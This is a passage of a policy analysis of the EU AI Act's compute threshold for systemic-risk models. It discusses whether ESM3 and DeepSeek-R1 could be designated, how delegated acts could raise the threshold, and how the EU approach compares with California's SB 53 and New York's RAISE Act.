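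The guidelines contain an exception for a model that fails the test but still "displays significant generality". To apply it to ESM3, the Commission would have to accept that many tasks within protein science count as a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act's wording allows this reading because it does not say whether the tasks must come from different fields. But the same reasoning could cover a weather model that forecasts rain, wind, floods and crop damage, and the Commission has excluded models of that kind.

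Qureshi and colleagues have a stronger point about Annex XIII, where criterion (d) names biological sequences as an example of inputs and outputs. Lawmakers evidently had biological risks in mind, but this does not show that they considered a pure protein model general-purpose. The example also fits a language model that can read and write genetic sequences, which would clearly qualify as general-purpose.

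The paper also appears to attach the wrong compute figure to the open version. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the published figure. That figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. For that version, it would correspond to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or a little over two passes through the data.

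This weakens the case considerably. The open version, on which Qureshi and colleagues base their argument about misuse, would fail the indicative test for general-purpose models on compute (10^23 FLOP) as well as on language. Its training could reach 10^23 FLOP only with about 15 passes through the data. The version that passes on compute is available only through an API. Because the sizes come from separate training runs, the Commission would probably treat them as separate models, so designating the largest would not cover the one that anyone can download.

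If the Commission accepted ESM3 as general-purpose, it would still need to show equivalent capabilities or impact. ESM3 could not be tested on the benchmarks that compare language models, but criterion (d) refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, so the Commission could compare it with other protein models. A model can lead in protein design without being dangerous, so the Commission would also want experiments that measure how much ESM3 helps someone with limited training. The criteria on users would add little, because people who download a model need not register with its provider as end users.

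ESM3 is therefore a weak candidate for designation under the present rules, even if the worry behind the proposal is reasonable. Qureshi and colleagues suggest several changes. The Commission could revise its guidelines without new legislation, for example by dropping the language requirement for models that do many tasks within one field. Lawmakers could go further and amend the Act to allow the designation of models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls, though these would not stop someone inside the EU. None of these changes would recover copies of the open version that people already have.

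### An efficient language model

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is plainly general-purpose. It has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on the same base. If the later stages added a quarter to the compute, as Erben and colleagues' figures suggest, the total rises to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the 10^25 threshold. Because both models come from one large pre-training run by one provider, the Commission would treat them as one model, and a single decision would cover both.

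| Criterion | What the evidence suggests for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Very large in total, moderate per token |
| (b) Data | A large data set; outsiders cannot easily judge its quality |
| (c) Compute | Against designation, at roughly a third to two fifths of the threshold |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text, with no special type such as biological sequences |
| (e) Capabilities | For designation in early 2025, when R1 was a strong reasoning model; against it in December 2026 |
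| (f) and (g) Users | Uncertain, because many companies can host the open parameters |

The evidence for designating R1 on capability was strongest before the Commission could act on it. R1 came out in January 2025, but the Commission could not designate models until 2 August 2025. By December 2026 the leading models are far ahead of R1, so the only remaining ground would be its reach, and relying on reach raises legal doubts. Most of its users have probably also moved to newer models.

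A bad test could also have decided R1's case. R1 placed 31st in Hobbhahn and colleagues' table because of a limit on answer length, and an official who relied on that ranking would have seen no reason to designate it.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, is so small that its training compute is very probably below the threshold. It scored 88.9% on GPQA-diamond, less than seven points behind the best score that Vals AI recorded. Because the test is nearly saturated, this small gap is weak evidence for designation. The Commission would need results from harder tests, including long tasks with tools, before designating Qwen.

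Delay can weaken the Commission's case even when the evidence is good. Suppose a small model equals the best models when it comes out in January. The panel notices in February, the AI Office tests the model until April, the provider answers a draft decision in May, and the Commission decides in June. By then the leading models have improved, and the provider can argue that its model is no longer among them. The guidelines fix the comparison at the date of notification for rebuttals but set no date for designations, so the Commission might prefer the date of its tests and the provider the date of the decision.

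The Commission also has to find such models. DeepSeek published the figures for V3 voluntarily, but other providers below the threshold have no duty to notify, and those that qualify for the open-source exemption need not keep technical documentation for the authorities either. If a developer publishes little about a model, the first sign that it may warrant designation could be an unexpectedly high score on a third-party leaderboard.

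Designation would matter more to an open-source developer than to most other developers, because it would also end the open-source exemptions. The added duties would apply to the developer, but other companies could keep hosting the parameters they had already downloaded.

### The public list

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires, or to have announced a designation under either part of Article 52. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). That designation covers the service, not the models behind it, so it does not put any of them in the systemic-risk class.

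The missing list causes problems for companies that modify other developers' models, because their duties can depend on whether the original is a systemic-risk model. A company can guess the answer if the original is far above the threshold. But whether an efficient model below the threshold counts depends on a Commission decision, and without a list the company would have to ask the provider or the AI Office.

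The Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes the list. This could justify leaving out a model whose provider notified the Commission before training, since listing it would reveal a planned training run to competitors. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to leave out a designated model that is already on sale. But Article 52(6) requires only a list of models, so the Commission could name a model without explaining which Annex XIII criteria it based the designation on.

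## Changing the threshold, or having a rule without exceptions

Rebuttals and designations correct the compute threshold's errors one model at a time. If the threshold is too high or too low, the same error recurs with every new model. The Commission can also change the threshold, which affects all models at once. California and New York instead set a compute threshold from which no provider can request an exemption.

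### The power to change the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could make a change necessary.

"Shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when it arises. In 2015 the General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals, but in that case the Commission had missed a deadline set by law. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that a change had become necessary. Lawmakers have set a deadline for other delegated acts, on high-risk systems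 that product-safety laws already cover. The text of the Digital Omnibus on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the Commission to adopt those by 2 August 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that Article 51(3) also lacks a formula for automatic adjustment.

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law. A delegated act could clearly raise the compute threshold or add a benchmark, but abolishing the rebuttal or exempting companies with low revenue would almost certainly need new legislation.

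Article 97 sets out the procedure:

1. The Commission consults experts appointed by the member states. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.
3. Each of them has three months to object and can extend the period for both by another three. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it.
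4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both say that they will not object.

The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

If the Commission publishes a draft in February 2027 and adopts it in March, the new threshold could apply from June, or from September if the Parliament or the Council asks for more time. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.6 between February and September. The Commission would therefore have to choose a threshold for autumn models that nobody has trained yet.

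### What happens to models between the old line and the new

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. It could still be classified as having systemic risk, because Article 51(1)(a) covers any model that has such capabilities. But its compute alone would no longer require the provider to notify the Commission, and the Commission would have to prove that the model belonged in the class.

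A higher threshold would also give obsolete models a way out of the presumption, which Article 52 does not. If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Meta would not have to rebut it. Companies that modify a systemic-risk model without being able to estimate its original compute could also use more compute before they count as providers. Their limit is a third of the threshold, so it would presumably rise from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

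The Commission would lose some of its early warning. It could still ask most providers for compute figures, because Article 53 requires them in the technical documentation, but it would have to know which providers to ask.

### The pressure to raise it

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). For example, Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral trained Mistral Large with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 with 2.1 × 10^25, both above the present threshold but far below 10^26.

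Experts with no such interest also supported a revision. Bertuzzi names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among those who wanted the Commission to revise the threshold and add a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has one in Article 52(2), though in July 2025 the Commission had only just explained how it would work. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

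In February 2026 the Commission drew up an internal list of priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the list included the review of the compute threshold. The list omitted the criteria for designating models, which Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, names among the rules that the Commission had "de-prioritized". It was unclear whether they would come in 2026 at all.

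Raising the threshold first would leave more models to designation, so the Commission would rely more heavily on the Annex XIII criteria while postponing the act that could clarify them. It would be better to do both together or to start with the criteria.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although tens of models were expected to pass the old one within months. No draft appears to have followed by early December 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51. The threshold does not appear in Uuk's summary of the AI Board's 18 November meeting or in the European Commission's list of the scientific panel's first areas of work. The board next meets in early March 2027.

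### Following the 10 to 20 most advanced models

Where to set a new threshold depends on its purpose, and Erben and colleagues distinguish two. A threshold meant to cover every model with a certain level of ability has to fall over time, because developers reach that level with less and less compute. A threshold meant to cover the leading models has to rise as their training runs grow. The second purpose fits the Act better, since Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

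They recommend the second and suggest keeping the threshold at a level that covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In 2025 they thought that level was 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably presented no systemic risk. The regulator's capacity is part of the argument. A unit of 36 people, the size Stan reported in July 2026, would have almost two people per model if it oversaw 20 models, but only about one person for every two models if it oversaw 65.

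There are several ways to keep the threshold in the right place:

- **A formula.** The threshold could be, for instance, a tenth of the largest known training run. Nobody would have to decide anything, but a single very large run would then release other companies' models. Erben and colleagues also expect companies to disclose runs selectively in order to influence the line.
- **Fixed reviews.** The regulator would reconsider the number once or twice a year after consulting industry and experts. Providers could time their training around the reviews.
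- **Continuous assessment.** A permanent expert body would watch the field and propose changes when they were needed. This responds fastest but makes planning harder for companies.

Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment, but also suggest two reviews a year. With reviews six months apart, they would set the threshold high enough to allow for a doubling of training compute between reviews. The regulator could publish non-binding ranges for future thresholds to help companies plan.

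The Article 97 procedure fits this timetable poorly. If the Parliament and the Council use their full six months, one change enters into force just as the next review is due. The Commission might try to put a schedule of increases into a single act, say 10^26 now and 2 × 10^26 six months later, since the two institutions can only accept or reject an act. Article 51(3) does not rule this out, but the Commission would have to show that an increase fixed in advance still reflected the state of the art.

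The proposal also assumes that the largest training runs produce the best models. Erben and colleagues admit that this could fail if efficiency grew faster than compute. They would respond to abilities spreading to smaller models with the Act's other instruments, such as designation, and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models along with the few efficient ones.

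### Three possible thresholds

Forecasts allow a rough estimate of how many models each threshold would catch in December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* starts from about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81. If the counts grow at a steady percentage rate between those dates, there would be about 60 models above 10^25 and about 10 above 10^26 in December 2026. Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027.

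| Threshold | Models above it in mid-2025, from Epoch AI's list | Rough number in December 2026 | What it leaves to designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 60 or more | Very efficient or distilled models, as DeepSeek-R1 was in early 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 with published estimates: Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 | 10 to 30 | Also strong models from medium-sized runs; in mid-2025 these would have included GPT-4.5 |
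| 10^27 FLOP | None with a published estimate | Perhaps a few | Most of the models that compete with the very largest |

The figures for 10^27 are the least certain. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate), one would have passed 10^27 around the end of that year. Companies now rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so the real number could be higher than the one in the table.

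A threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes closest to the target of 10 to 20 models, but only briefly, because even the lower of the two estimates would pass 20 during 2027. The threshold is also hard for outsiders to apply. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be on either side.

A threshold of 10^27 would cause serious errors. Even a threshold of 2.5 × 10^26 in the summer of 2025 would have covered Grok 4 but not Claude Opus 4, although the assessments that Transformer mentions did not find Grok 4 markedly better. The Commission would have had to designate Claude Opus 4, a leading model, only because its developer was more efficient.

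Raising the threshold would also leave models that reach their abilities by means other than training compute further below it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The second model would be below all three thresholds, at a tenth of the present one and a hundredth of the one that Erben and colleagues recommend.

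### Replacing compute with a test of capability

Some critics want to change what the Commission measures. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best measure and proposes them as an alternative to compute. It would make them optional because benchmarks become saturated and go out of use too quickly to give companies legal certainty. The paper also asks for a quick delegated act to raise the compute threshold to 10^26.

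The option would favour providers, who could choose whichever measure kept their models out of the systemic-risk class. A company with a weak model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP would choose the capability test, while a company whose model matched the leading models after 5 × 10^24 FLOP would stay with the compute threshold. The option could therefore remove models from the class but not add any. A fairer version would presume high-impact capabilities if a model passed either threshold, and would let providers above the compute threshold rebut the presumption with test results, as they can now.

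The details of such a test would matter. For modified versions of a systemic-risk model, drafts of the Code of Practice would have lifted some duties if the new version scored no higher than the original on any leading general benchmark. The industry paper would require this only in a majority of categories, and suggests six, from general reasoning to advanced software engineering. A modified model could improve sharply in two of them, programming and working autonomously, and still pass on the other four. Those two abilities matter most for cyber offence and loss of control.

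Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) make a more general objection in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*. Technological neutrality means that a law should not favour one technical design over another, but a compute threshold does, because a company can reach the same capability through distillation or a specialised small model and stay below it. Meyers and colleagues doubt that training compute is a sufficient, "or even necessary", criterion for estimating risk, and recommend that the AI Office reconsider the role of compute. They wrote the issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though the paper gives only its authors' views.

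The criticism is fair but does not include a replacement rule. A neutral rule would have to refer to what models can do, and the Commission would need a benchmark method like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed and would have to keep its reference model up to date. Providers could not apply the rule before training.

Meyers and colleagues would put more emphasis on the period after release. Providers of general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk class currently have no comparable duty to monitor their models on the market or report serious incidents. The Commission is therefore less likely to hear about failures of a model that the threshold misses. Requiring every provider to report serious incidents would take new legislation, but it would reduce the harm from classification mistakes and help uncover them sooner.

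The Commission could do part of this by delegated act, since Article 51(3) lets it add benchmarks. Its 2025 guidelines imply that developers would then have to notify it of any model that met such a benchmark, even if the model's compute was low. Small developers would need to know when to test. The Commission could spare most of them from testing by requiring it only above, say, 10^24 FLOP, though that would again exempt some models on the basis of compute.

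### California and New York

The figure of 10^26 comes from a 2023 US order, Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than that many operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state lawmakers kept the figure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release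 a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's law. The RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue figures as that law, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

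Neither law lets a developer argue that its model is too weak to be covered, or lets an official extend coverage to a strong model below the threshold. A developer needs only two figures, training operations and revenue, to know which duties it has, and it can work out both before training starts. The state does not have to compare the developer's model with others.

The price is that some errors stay uncorrected:

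| Hypothetical developer | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $600 million; a mediocre model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Full duties | Full duties, but the provider can contest the presumption |
| Revenue of $100 million; a leading model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties only | Full duties |
| Revenue of $10 billion; a leading model trained with 8 × 10^24 | No frontier duties for this model | No presumption, but the Commission can designate the model |

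The first error burdens a developer much less in California than it would in the EU if the EU abolished its rebuttal and kept its present duties. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far below the EU's. A company covered by mistake has some extra paperwork, which makes California's lack of a rebuttal easier to defend.

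The third error is harder to excuse. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, 4% of the state laws' compute threshold, and no evidence about its abilities could have brought it under those laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to address part of this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have included some small models without anyone having to test them.

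Without a rebuttal, arguments about classification would be about how much compute was used, and for a model near the threshold the answer can depend on the estimation method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the existing compute rules it examines has an independent technical mechanism to verify the figures developers report.

The revenue test is more useful for the European debate than the higher compute threshold. France and Germany want to spare smaller local companies, and a revenue test does that directly without exempting the largest companies' models. But Article 51 classifies models regardless of who makes them, so the EU would have to amend the Act to adopt one.

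### How much testing each option needs

None of these options avoids evaluation altogether, but they need it at different points.

| Option | To set the line | To apply it | To correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25, with rebuttal and designation | None | None | A great deal, one model at a time |
| Raise the threshold at regular reviews | Tests of a sample of models near the line | None | Fewer rebuttals, more designations |
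| Tie the threshold to the largest training run | None | None, but the compute figures must be reliable | Tests of models from more efficient developers |
| Use a capability score | Choosing and renewing the benchmarks and the reference model | Tests of every model that might reach the score | Checks for deliberate or careless underperformance |
| Fixed compute line without exceptions | None, if lawmakers accept a rough number | None | Tests to tell lawmakers how often the line is wrong |

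Under the last option, such findings can inform updates to the law. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definitions. The department can count large training runs without testing any models, but it cannot tell from the count whether dangerous models fall outside the law. SB 53's duties also involve testing, since large developers must explain in their frameworks how they determine whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

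The Commission could review a proposed threshold fairly cheaply by testing ten models just above it and ten just below. Within the limits that Hobbhahn and colleagues set, running six benchmarks on these 20 models would take at most 360 working days and cost at most $120,000. The results could also supply the reference scores that providers need for rebuttals. But such a small sample would reveal only large errors. If one of the ten models above the threshold matched the leading models, the true share among similar models could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%.

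Erben and colleagues would also use the evaluations of models already classified as posing systemic risk. If these consistently found little risk, the regulator would raise the threshold. However, Article 55 requires such evaluations only for models in this class, so they can show that the threshold is too low but not that it is too high. To check whether it is too high, the Commission would have to test models outside the class.
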